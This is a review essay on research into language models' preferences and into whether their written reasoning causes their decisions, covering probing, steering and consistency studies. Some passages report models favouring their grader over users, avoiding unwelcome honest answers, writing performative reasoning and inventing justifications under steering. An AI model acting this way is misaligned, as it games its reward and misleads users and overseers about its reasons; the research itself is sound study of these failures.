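Anyone who uses a model to weigh costs against benefits needs to know how much better one option is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They asked the models for the most the person would pay for an item. They also presented two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

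The answers should be consistent with each other. Suppose a model answers that a person would pay up to $400 for a morning flight that costs $300, and up to $350 for an evening flight that costs $280. The person then gains $100 from the morning flight and $70 from the evening one, so the evening flight would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally good. If the model instead answers that the evening flight could cost $20 more and still be equally good, an assistant that relies on the maximum prices will book the morning flight, while one that relies on the direct comparison will book the evening flight.

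Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers. For each of nine described preferences, they then looked for a set of dollar values for the items that would reproduce those averages. For five of the six models, no set of values worked for any of the nine preferences. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, none worked for four of them. The smallest achievable errors averaged between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in one of 48 comparisons for GPT-5.5 and in six of 48 for Claude Opus 4.8.

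This matters to anyone who delegates shopping to a model, but it is indirect evidence about models' own preferences, because they were judging what somebody else would pay. People also give inconsistent prices when a question changes form, and the study did not compare the models with people. The result agrees with Buchanan and Foster's finding that the order of models' preferences is steadier than their strength.

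### Choosing a task and then doing it

In most of these studies, the model's answer had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers work on the tasks they chose. Each model wrote its choice on the first line and then completed, or at least began, the task. The longest tasks came from GDPval, a collection of realistic professional assignments, and the researchers cut those off after 300 tokens without warning the model.

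One experiment had models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Half the task types were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words, writing Roman numerals) and half were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). At the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, which Wang and colleagues call tedium aversion. A general preference for less effort would not explain this, because it would apply equally to creative tasks. The effect was stronger in more capable models, clearly among the nine that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83) and less certainly among the nine that never do (0.58).

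Models also made similar choices about which questions to answer. They favoured questions that asked them to explain concepts over those that asked for ethical judgements or product recommendations. They also tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Between two otherwise similar questions, a model would pick the one where an honest answer would not be unwelcome an estimated 86% of the time.

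The models' favourite questions were ones the researchers had inferred from essays the models wrote when free to write about anything. This is a promising sign of a stable preference, since the same inclination appears in free writing and in forced choices. A less interesting explanation is that a network that readily produces reflective essays may simply give more probability to a question that invites one.

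More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 on the questions. Part of that trend comes from position bias, the tendency to favour an option because it comes first or second. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first of two equally attractive options 257 times for every time it picked the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option by about 40 to 1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no bias. Models that reason before answering were much less biased on average.

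When Wang and colleagues excluded models with strong position bias, the correlation on the questions weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance. They prefer the unfiltered figures because a model whose choices form a cycle is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust a model with choices. The filtered figures are more relevant to whether capable models have more settled preferences, but they are inconclusive.

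Having to do the task gives the model's choice a real consequence, but it does not show that the consequence matters to the model. Economists pay their subjects because they can assume that people want money, whereas nobody can yet assume that a model minds sorting 160 words.

### Preferred rewards that do not improve the work

Offering a reward tests more directly whether an outcome matters to a chooser. Zhou and Ackerman did this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the study whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of left-out choices. They asked seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third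 in the other. Three other models judged the two texts without seeing the promised reward.

If the utilities worked as incentives, the models should have written better texts for the outcomes they preferred. Those texts won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and no model showed a reliable effect on any of the four tasks. Larger gaps in utility did not change the result, nor did letting the models reason before writing the essays.

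The same judges easily detected other changes:

| What changed in the prompt | Texts compared | Share won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome promised | High-ranked or low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Appeal to effort | Strong appeal or none | 76.8% |
| Role | "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | Harmful cause or none | 40.5% |

The models therefore had room to improve, and the judges could tell when they did. Reports on technical failures grew by 66 words on average after an appeal to effort, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

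The last row complicates the conclusion that consequences have no effect, because models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, such as a cause that their training had probably taught them to reject. In the main experiment, even low-ranked outcomes saved lives in three of the four kinds of outcome. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that fine differences among mostly good outcomes do not motivate these models, but weaker evidence that no outcome does. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models.

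Preferences also carry over imperfectly to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices in the last round of several games with predictions from preferences fitted to their answers elsewhere. Models have no later moves to plan for in that round, so a failure to look ahead cannot explain a mismatch. The predictions were still inaccurate, most consistently about how much money the model itself would end up with.

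### Does a preference have to motivate?

An economist who treats a preference as a summary of choices would count the rankings in Zhou and Ackerman's study as preferences, because they predict choices between descriptions. But economists normally use preferences to predict what people will do in new circumstances, and here that prediction failed. If wanting something means being disposed to bring it about, the rankings are not desires.

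Philosophers who take a preference to be a judgement can be more lenient, because a person may sincerely think it better to save 1,000 strangers than 100 without working harder to save them. A good surgeon operates with the same care on patients she likes and patients she doesn't. Perhaps the models wrote equally well in both conditions because the request was the same. On this reading, the appeals to effort worked because they changed the request.

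But the surgeon also shows whom she likes in other ways, such as by inviting them to dinner. A ranking that appears only when someone asks for it is closer to an opinion than to a preference that could guide behavior. We can fairly call it an evaluation, as long as we don't infer that the model will pursue what it ranks highly.

The word "preference" fits models' choices between tasks better. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between thousands of pairs of tasks, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a probe to predict those utilities from the network's internal activity. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B. They then steered that model by adding the probe's direction to the activity for one task, the target, and subtracting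 it from the activity for the other. The model chose the target task in about 1% to 99% of trials, depending on the sign and strength of the steering. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

This is good evidence that Gemma represents how favourable a task is and that this representation helps determine its choice. Steering did not work this way on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, so the finding may not hold for other models. Still, it suggests that the results on motivation differ because a model actually chooses which task to do next but only reads about funding for pandas.

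### The chooser as a character

Gilg and colleagues also told Gemma to play other characters, including an evil one. The probe rated harmful tasks below harmless ones under the default character, but above them under the evil one. The ratings from a second probe, trained on a separate network that only encodes the text, did not reverse, so the change was probably more than a response to different words. The same internal direction now tracked the evil character's preferences.

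Some researchers conclude that a language model is like an actor or an author, and that the preferences belong to the part it plays, so it is a mistake to ask what the network prefers. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, notes that chatbots can adopt an endless variety of personas, and writes of a "radically fractured form of selfhood". *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, develops this role-play view. It argues that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, because predicting how a story continues requires a model of what the people in it believe and want. Post-training then selects and refines one character, called the Assistant. In Anthropic's summary, a user is in an important sense talking to this character and not to the AI itself.

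The best evidence for this account comes from how training generalises. Models trained to write insecure code that users didn't ask for also begin to express a wish to harm people. The same code examples don't have this effect when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. This difference makes sense if training changes what kind of character the network portrays, because writing insecure code suggests malice only when nobody asked for it. The difference would be hard to explain if training only instilled coding habits.

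The role-play view can also explain much of the evidence on preferences. A novelist who has written a detective's every case may never have decided whether the detective prefers apples to pears, and might answer differently on different days. Similarly, post-training makes the Assistant helpful but does little to determine which of two jokes it finds funnier. We would expect a model to show several preference orderings where its character is undefined. Calling a model a "world-class" writer changes the character it plays and improves the writing, whereas promising it an outcome it prefers doesn't change the character. A model playing a decent character might also do worse work for a harmful cause.

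Tedium aversion fits this view less well. People dislike tedious work, and a network that learned its characters from human writing may have given the Assistant the same dislike. But Wang and colleagues point out that developers train models to act as helpful assistants, who ought not to avoid dull tasks. If one can always add a human weakness to the character, the view risks explaining any result. It is useful when it predicts a result in advance, as it does for the requested and unrequested insecure code.

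### Which entity has the preferences?

If the preferences belong to something other than the network, researchers have to decide what to test for consistency. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that its behaviour can be interpreted in terms of beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them.

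On this view, the cycles that Chawla and colleagues found are much weaker evidence of irrationality. The researchers put each comparison to the model separately, so the answers came from thousands of different conversations. If each conversation is a different chooser, a cycle in the totals is no more irrational than a cycle in an election. Ford and colleagues also asked each question in a new conversation. Putting all the questions in one conversation would be a fairer test of Chalmers's entity, though an easier one, since the model could stay consistent by copying its earlier answers. But defending the rationality of each conversation in this way means giving up the claim that the model as a whole has one set of preferences, and a client relies on that claim when delegating a thousand decisions.

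In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin consider two other ways to draw the boundaries of a mind. The first identifies the mind with the part of a conversation during which a single persona is active, so a new persona means a new mind. The second identifies it with the mechanisms in a model that are at work whenever that persona is active, which would make the Assistant one mind across many conversations. Both proposals need personas to be distinct and stable, as *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) locates the character in the conversation itself, where a user and one or more models sustain it together. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had objected that a character cannot have a continuous psychology if several models take turns producing it. The paper replies that this objection mistakes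 the character for part of a particular model.

### Is a stable character agent enough?

Critics use the role-play view to argue that a model has no preferences of its own, just as an actor playing Macbeth doesn't want to kill Duncan. But people say this because the actor has other desires, such as getting through the performance and going home. If a network has no desires apart from those of the character it plays, the character's preferences are the only ones present, and the comparison gives no reason to call them fake.

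Researchers do not yet know whether a model has preferences of its own behind the character it plays. Marks and colleagues contrast two views. In the first, the network is like an alien wearing the Assistant as a mask to pursue its own goals. In the second, it is like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no goals. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that all the characters shared and found no clear sign of them, which is modest evidence against the first view. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues favour the first view, since the snapshot from late in training favoured its grader over the users and leaders a helpful assistant might be expected to serve. A defender of the second view can reply that training had turned the character into one that cares about its scores. Researchers could test this by having the same snapshot play very different characters. If a hermit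 and a villain also wrote whatever the grader preferred, the tendency would probably belong to the network rather than the character.

Unlike Macbeth's, the character's choices can have real effects. An assistant that decides to sell a customer's shares really sells them. Its default personality also lasts, because developers train it into the model's weights. Anthropic researchers compared the internal activity of three models across many personas and found that it varied most with how closely the persona resembled the trained assistant. Evaluators and consultants were close to the assistant, while ghosts and hermits were far from it. People also behave differently as parents, employees and friends, and nobody concludes from this that they have no preferences.

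The more easily a model's trained character can be replaced, the less it resembles a person. A short instruction was enough to reverse Gemma's preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones. Few adults told to play a villain would change that much, and those who played along would mostly keep their own preferences about what to do in earnest. Wang and colleagues didn't ask models to play another character, and they found strong, widely shared preferences between kinds of question. The trained character is therefore a reasonable candidate for an agent with preferences, mainly about the kinds of work it does, as long as nobody replaces it with another. Several of the models had no single ranking on matters that their training never settled, such as which stranger to sacrifice.

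## Whether the written reasoning produces the decision

An agent with no settled ranking of its options can still decide by weighing them on the spot. Reasoning models appear to do this in writing before they answer. The writing counts as deliberation only if a different balance of considerations in the writing would have led to a different decision.

Suppose the assistant facing the $100 gamble writes that the $5 is the user's bus fare and then advises keeping it. To find out whether that sentence mattered, researchers could delete it from the assistant's reasoning, leave the user's question unchanged, and let the assistant finish. If the assistant now recommends the gamble, the sentence may have made the difference. But any change to the text might change the answer, so researchers would also have to delete an irrelevant sentence of the same length and compare the effects. Few experiments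 do all of this. A model that fails the test has not deliberated in writing on any account of deliberation. Passing it would still not satisfy Boghossian, who also requires a reasoner to take the considerations to support the conclusion.

### Why written steps can matter and why they need not

Writing lets a network carry a calculation further than its layers allow in a single pass. A network that can follow only four links of a chain of variables in one pass cannot follow 20 at once, but it can write down the value it reaches after the fourth link. The next pass can take that value as input and continue from there, so on a problem like this the network depends on the written steps to reach the answer.

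The gamble is much shorter, requiring only one multiplication and one comparison, which a capable network can do in a single pass. Each token of the answer can also draw directly on the question, bypassing the written reasoning, and rewarding correct answers doesn't prevent this. Millière and Buckner contrast this with a person working through a proof on paper, who relies on each line to write the next.

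Generating text can also improve a model's answer when the meaning of the text contributes nothing. Each extra token gives the network another pass, which may carry out calculations unrelated to the token's meaning. The models that passed more tests of the axioms of rational choice after reasoning may therefore have improved because of the extra passes rather than the reasons they wrote.

### Decisions that probes can read before the reasoning starts

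Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for decisions made before a model writes out its reasoning. They gave two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, some requests that required a tool, such as a weather service, and some that did not. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it wrote its first token of reasoning, and trained a probe to predict from that activity whether the model would later call a tool.

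They scored the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The probe gives every case a number, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a tool call gets a higher number than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three cases with tool calls get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two cases without get 0.5 and 0.2. The case with the tool call has the higher number in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

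The probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test questions, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. Their early predictions matched their predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

Being able to predict a decision doesn't show that the model has already made it. A friend may correctly predict which car a careful buyer will choose, even though the buyer chooses only after comparing the cars. Some of the test prompts also listed no tools, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting that no available tool fitted the request.

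Steering provides stronger evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average difference in early activity between cases with and without tool calls. Adding this difference to the network's activity should encourage a tool call, and subtracting it should discourage one. The table gives the share of 100 decisions that flipped at the strongest setting:

| Model and questions | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
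|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the decisions.

When steering flipped a decision, the model often wrote reasons for the new one. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen wrote that it could not play the song. With steering, it wrote that the volume tool might be what the user wanted and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the reasoning before and after steering. On the When2Call questions, they agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls that steering had induced in Qwen. They classified 53 of those as cases where Qwen had invented support, such as a wish the user had never expressed.

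Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode a choice of action before they begin to deliberate in text. The steering results do not quite establish this, because the researchers kept the steering on while the model wrote, so it could have taken effect at any point. Steering also flipped more of Qwen's decisions with reasoning on than with it off (62% against 29% for induced calls on When2Call). A longer text gives the steering more tokens to act on, but the difference may also mean that steering changed the decisions partly by changing the reasoning. In that case, an early inclination affects the action through the written text.

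### Changes of mind that change nothing

Developers hope that reasoning will help models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), using four open models. A probe of the network's activity at the first token of reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The token itself predicted very little.

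Researchers tested how long the outcome stayed open by keeping the first 20% of a piece of reasoning and having the model continue to a final answer eight times. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. Seven refusals out of eight give 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. The average was below 0.2 for every model, so most outcomes were settled by that point, though some weighing may have taken place in the first 20% of the text.

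Ri and colleagues also looked at passages where the reasoning turned from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse. Between 15% and 34% of the texts contained such a turn. They generated 100 final answers from the text just before each turn and 100 from the text after it, and calculated

shift = s × (refusal rate after − refusal rate before)

where s is +1 for a turn towards refusal and −1 for a turn towards compliance. If a turn towards refusal raises the refusal rate from 30% to 80%, the shift is 0.5. Between 71% and 92% of the turns had no statistically significant effect. About three-quarters of all turns came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed, so the model was writing as if torn over a question on which its answer hardly varied.

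The best sign of deliberation in the study comes from the exceptions, the turns that did have a significant effect. These moved the answers in the stated direction 87–98% of the time, as one would expect if an undecided model had come across a consideration and responded to it.

Inserting outside text into the reasoning can also change these decisions. Three methods that add safety reminders cut Phi-4-Reasoning's compliance with harmful requests from 47% to about 32%, but they also raised its refusals of harmless ones from 39% to about 71%. The reminders made the model more cautious with both kinds of request but did not help it tell them apart.

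### Right answers after wrong steps

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes in *Beyond Semantics* because ordinary prose is hard to check step by step. They trained small transformers from scratch to find a path across a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example included a record of how a standard search algorithm, A*, had found the path. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance already travelled and estimated distance left. A program can therefore check every line of the record a trained model writes.

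Models trained on correct records sometimes wrote invalid ones and still found a correct path. The researchers then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that the steps had nothing to do with the maze being solved. These models performed about as well as the first group, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Reinforcement learning made more of the paths correct without making the records more valid.

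*Beyond Semantics* is strong evidence that intermediate text can accompany good answers without being a derivation of them. It is weaker evidence about assistants, because the maze models never learned a human language. An assistant learns from text in which conclusions are usually related to the reasons before them, and it probably carries that connection into its own answers.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar gap in grade-school mathematics, but one that depends on the length of the problem:

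| Operations in the problem | Correct answer and valid steps | Correct answers with invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.3% of problems | 0.5% of correct answers |
| 20 | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 39.7% | 31.6% |

Doubling the amount of training did not close the gap. Written reasoning that contains an invalid step may still have produced the answer, because the answer may depend on every step except the invalid one. But on the longest problems, a correct answer is poor evidence that the steps before it were valid.

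### Easy questions and hard ones

Much larger models show a clear difference between questions they can answer at once and questions they have to work out. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

Boppana and colleagues used three methods to predict a model's final answer from successive points in its reasoning. A probe predicted the answer from the network's internal activity. Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. A second language model read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the text had reached. If the probe can identify the answer long before the second model can, the reasoning is written as though the answer were still undecided, and the researchers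 call it performative.

They measured it by how far apart the two accuracies rise:

performativity = | slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the reader's accuracy |

averaged over the length of the text. A value near 0 means that each new stretch of text improves both predictions at the same rate.

| Model | MMLU-Redux (easier) | GPQA-Diamond (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
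| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Almost none of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the hard questions was performative, but a fair amount of GPT-OSS's still was. Forced answering also suggests that answers to hard questions depend on the written reasoning, and it is better evidence because it changes how much of that reasoning the model can use. On these questions, forced answers began near chance and improved as the model was given more of its own reasoning.

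Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers illustrate the contrast. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model went through all four options three times, while the probe predicted the same answer throughout with more than 90% confidence. On a question about Python 3, the probe first reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for Python 2. At the 38th step, the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

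Expressions of doubt were also more than a habit of style. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2% of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% in the other responses. But they did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence. This fits Ri and colleagues' findings, since a written doubt can be a sign of real uncertainty in the network without resolving it.

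How difficult a question is depends partly on the model. In smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probe was less accurate at the start of the reasoning on MMLU-Redux, and in the smallest model its accuracy began near chance. A small model may have to work out an answer that the large model can recall.

### Replacing the reasoning before a decision

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied a practical decision rather than a question about what to believe. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak up, for example to correct a wrong deadline. Speaking was right in about 13% of cases, so a system that never spoke would be about 87% accurate but would have an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

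Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probe's AUROC was still near 0.664 three-quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 immediately.

The late rise is less informative than the low start, because a probe at the end may just pick up the conclusion the model has already written. Mendi and Bent also found a modest early signal when they used complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones. Still, the contrast with the tool-use study is large, even though both used Qwen3 models. This may be because judging when to interrupt is harder than judging whether a tool fits a request, or because Mendi and Bent controlled more carefully for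 what a probe can learn from the prompt.

They then altered the reasoning text. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect came from breaking the usual format, because Qwen3-8B tends to default to speaking at almost every opportunity when it lacks proper reasoning. The difference of 12.6 percentage points, which is statistically reliable but modest, measures what the first half of the real reasoning contributed.

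Mendi and Bent also tried to train for more dependence on the written reasoning by giving a larger reward for a correct decision if finishing the reasoning had changed the decision. This did not work. They suggest that a model can earn the extra reward by learning to rely on the presence of some reasoning, whatever it contains.

A model's decisions can depend far more on its written reasoning when it has learned to act on that reasoning. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, replaced a driving model's reasoning with an incorrect version but left the camera images unchanged. The model's F1 score for navigation, which combines the share of its choices that were right with the share of the right choices it found, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

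This probably did not improve deliberation. The model mostly followed a mistaken note about the route, which a careful driver would have checked against the road. Lin and colleagues found that models trained to decide first and explain afterwards drove better than models that reasoned first, although the two groups' training also differed in other ways. A decision depends on weighing the evidence only if the evidence influences the text and the text influences the decision.

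The small effects in Ri's study and the large one here are compatible. A model usually writes reasoning that agrees with its initial inclination, so its own text seldom changes the outcome, even if somebody else's text would.

### Reasons given before and after a choice

Researchers can also test the role of reasons by changing when the model gives them. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They asked the models either to reason and then decide, or to decide and then explain. A separate model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight concerned consequences, such as the number of lives saved, and eight concerned duties or fairness, such as treating everyone equally.

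Models chose differently depending on whether they reasoned before or after deciding. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. Consequences made up about 53% of the reasons they gave beforehand and 62% of those they gave afterwards. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide at once rely on associations with kinds of people, such as doctors or criminals, and then justify the result by its consequences.

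Across models, reasons given before the decision also predicted how often a model saved the larger group better than reasons given afterward. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not establish that the reasons caused the decisions. Changing the order does show that reasoning first makes a difference, but without a control that replaces the reasoning with filler text, the difference could be due to the extra tokens rather than the content of the reasoning.

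### How people explain their own choices

People also give false reasons for what they do, usually in good faith. Psychologists call this confabulation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

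Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 that people will even defend a choice they did not make. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

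Qwen's account of why it should set the volume to 100 looks very similar to the reasons Johansson's participants gave. But Qwen wrote its reasons before acting, and they may have helped cause the action. Johansson's participants gave theirs after choosing, so they are closer to the models that decide first and explain afterwards.

Neither experiment shows that people never deliberate. The stockings were identical, so shoppers had nothing to weigh, and most people judge faces at a glance. Someone who adds up the rent, travel and heating costs of two flats may well take the one they had liked less. Similarly, a model that invents reasons under steering may still depend on its reasoning when it works through a hard problem. But the comparison with people is not evidence that models deliberate. The evidence that people deliberate comes from occasions when their thinking changed what they did,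 and researchers have to find such occasions for models separately.

### Plans that never appear in the text

A model may still reach a decision by comparing options inside the network when its written reasoning plays no part. The clearest example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had it complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before writing the second line, the model activated candidates that included "rabbit" and "habit". It ended the line in "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and wrote a line that led up to "green" when they inserted the representation of that word.

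The model therefore had at least two candidate rhymes available and built the line around one of them, without writing anything about the choice. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that a transformer trained on chess looks several moves ahead internally. If deliberation had to take place in text, none of this could count as deliberation, and by the same standard a person who silently tried out two rhymes would not be thinking about them.

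Ri and colleagues found that the signal for a refusal was weak while the network processed most of a request and rose sharply near the end. The network may have combined what it had processed to reach a decision, in which case it deliberated before producing any written reasoning. It may just as well have matched the request to a familiar type. A probe that detects only the decision cannot distinguish these possibilities. To do so, researchers would have to find representations of the separate considerations and show that changing one of them alters the decision in the expected direction.

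The rhyming experiment found competing options but no reasons for or against them, so it did not show that the model weighs reasons internally. Any internal weighing has to fit within the network's layers, so a long chain of considerations would still have to be written out. If the weighing does happen internally, the written reasoning is separate from it and may or may not describe it.

### When a decision is likely to depend on the text

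A model's decision is most likely to depend on its written reasoning when the problem takes more steps than the network can complete in one pass, and when the text contains intermediate results that later steps need. A capable model can decide on the $100 gamble without writing anything, so its paragraph about expected value probably doesn't produce the decision. If the user asks which of two mortgages will cost less over 25 years, with different fees and a rate that changes after five years, the model has to calculate figures and use them in later steps, and a mistake in one of them is likely to change its advice.

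Training also affects whether the written reasoning produces the decision. Mendi and Bent's model, trained on decisions alone, settled on a decision immediately, while Lin's driving model, which had learned to act on its reasoning, followed even bad reasoning. The outcome also has to be open when the model starts to write, and the turns in Ri's study could move answers because it was.

A choice can also be hard because the considerations are closely balanced, even if it takes few steps to work through, such as whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. Philosophers who write about deliberation often have such choices in mind, but the evidence that a model's decision depends on its written reasoning is much weaker for these choices than for science questions. Refusals were mostly predictable from the first token, even though Ri and colleagues had picked harder sets of harmful requests, and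 the content of the reasoning had only a modest effect on when Qwen spoke up. Researchers could learn more by changing one consideration at a time in a model's reasoning about choices on which it is evenly split, and comparing the effect with that of filler.

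## What success on hard problems and failure on easy ones show

Public argument about whether language models reason usually starts from what they get right and wrong. In November 2026 a model helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, which some people cite as evidence that models reason. In the same month, researchers at Google published a set of easy questions that the best models still sometimes fail, and other people cite those failures as evidence that models don't reason.

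### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is the underlying ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965 for speakers, who know their language's grammar but still make mistakes when they are tired. Millière and Buckner apply it to language models and stress that a model can fail at a task despite having the underlying ability, or succeed without it.

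A correct answer is misleading evidence of reasoning if the model recalled it from training data that contained the same question or a similar one, or if the model relied on a shallow cue that happened to go with the right answer. Models that solve advanced mathematics problems have failed variations on the riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A model that answers "they weigh the same" whenever metal and feathers appear together gets the original riddle right but fails when asked to compare one kilogram of metal with two of feathers.

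A system can fail a task despite having the ability being tested, because most tasks also require other abilities. A student who can solve equations will get a wrong answer after misreading a 7 as a 1, and an examiner who sees only the answer cannot tell what went wrong. A language model may also have to read an image correctly or fit its answer into a length limit.

Inferring an ability from a model's success requires ruling out memory, shallow cues and luck. A failure shows that the ability is missing only if no other obstacle could have caused it. If a model has already succeeded where memory and luck could not have helped, later failures on similar tasks suggest that it has the ability but uses it unreliably.

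### The puzzle dispute of 2025

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The models solved small puzzles but almost none beyond a certain size. Near that size they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more, and putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Many readers concluded that the models only imitated reasoning.

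Alex Lawsen replied in a short paper that listed Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that the models had to write out every move, and that the longest solutions did not fit within their output limits. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the 15-disc solution, models wrote one. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, so scores of zero on those did not measure the models' ability. Even a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete only about 36% of ten-disc puzzles without a mistake, because each solution takes 1,023 moves (0.999^1,023 ≈ 0.36).

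The reply did not explain all the failures. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzles in July 2025 and found that models still had trouble at around eight discs, which take only 255 moves. The same models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of passengers when a solution existed. Lawsen's program is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise. The models in the dispute are now long out of date, but it remains a clear example of how one score can mix knowledge of a procedure with the ability to carry it out hundreds of times without error.

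### A proof that nobody could have memorised

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

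A formal proof could also pass for the wrong reasons, because it proves a subtly different statement, relies on an extra assumption or exploits a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled these out. They used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the standard statement in Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics, and ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

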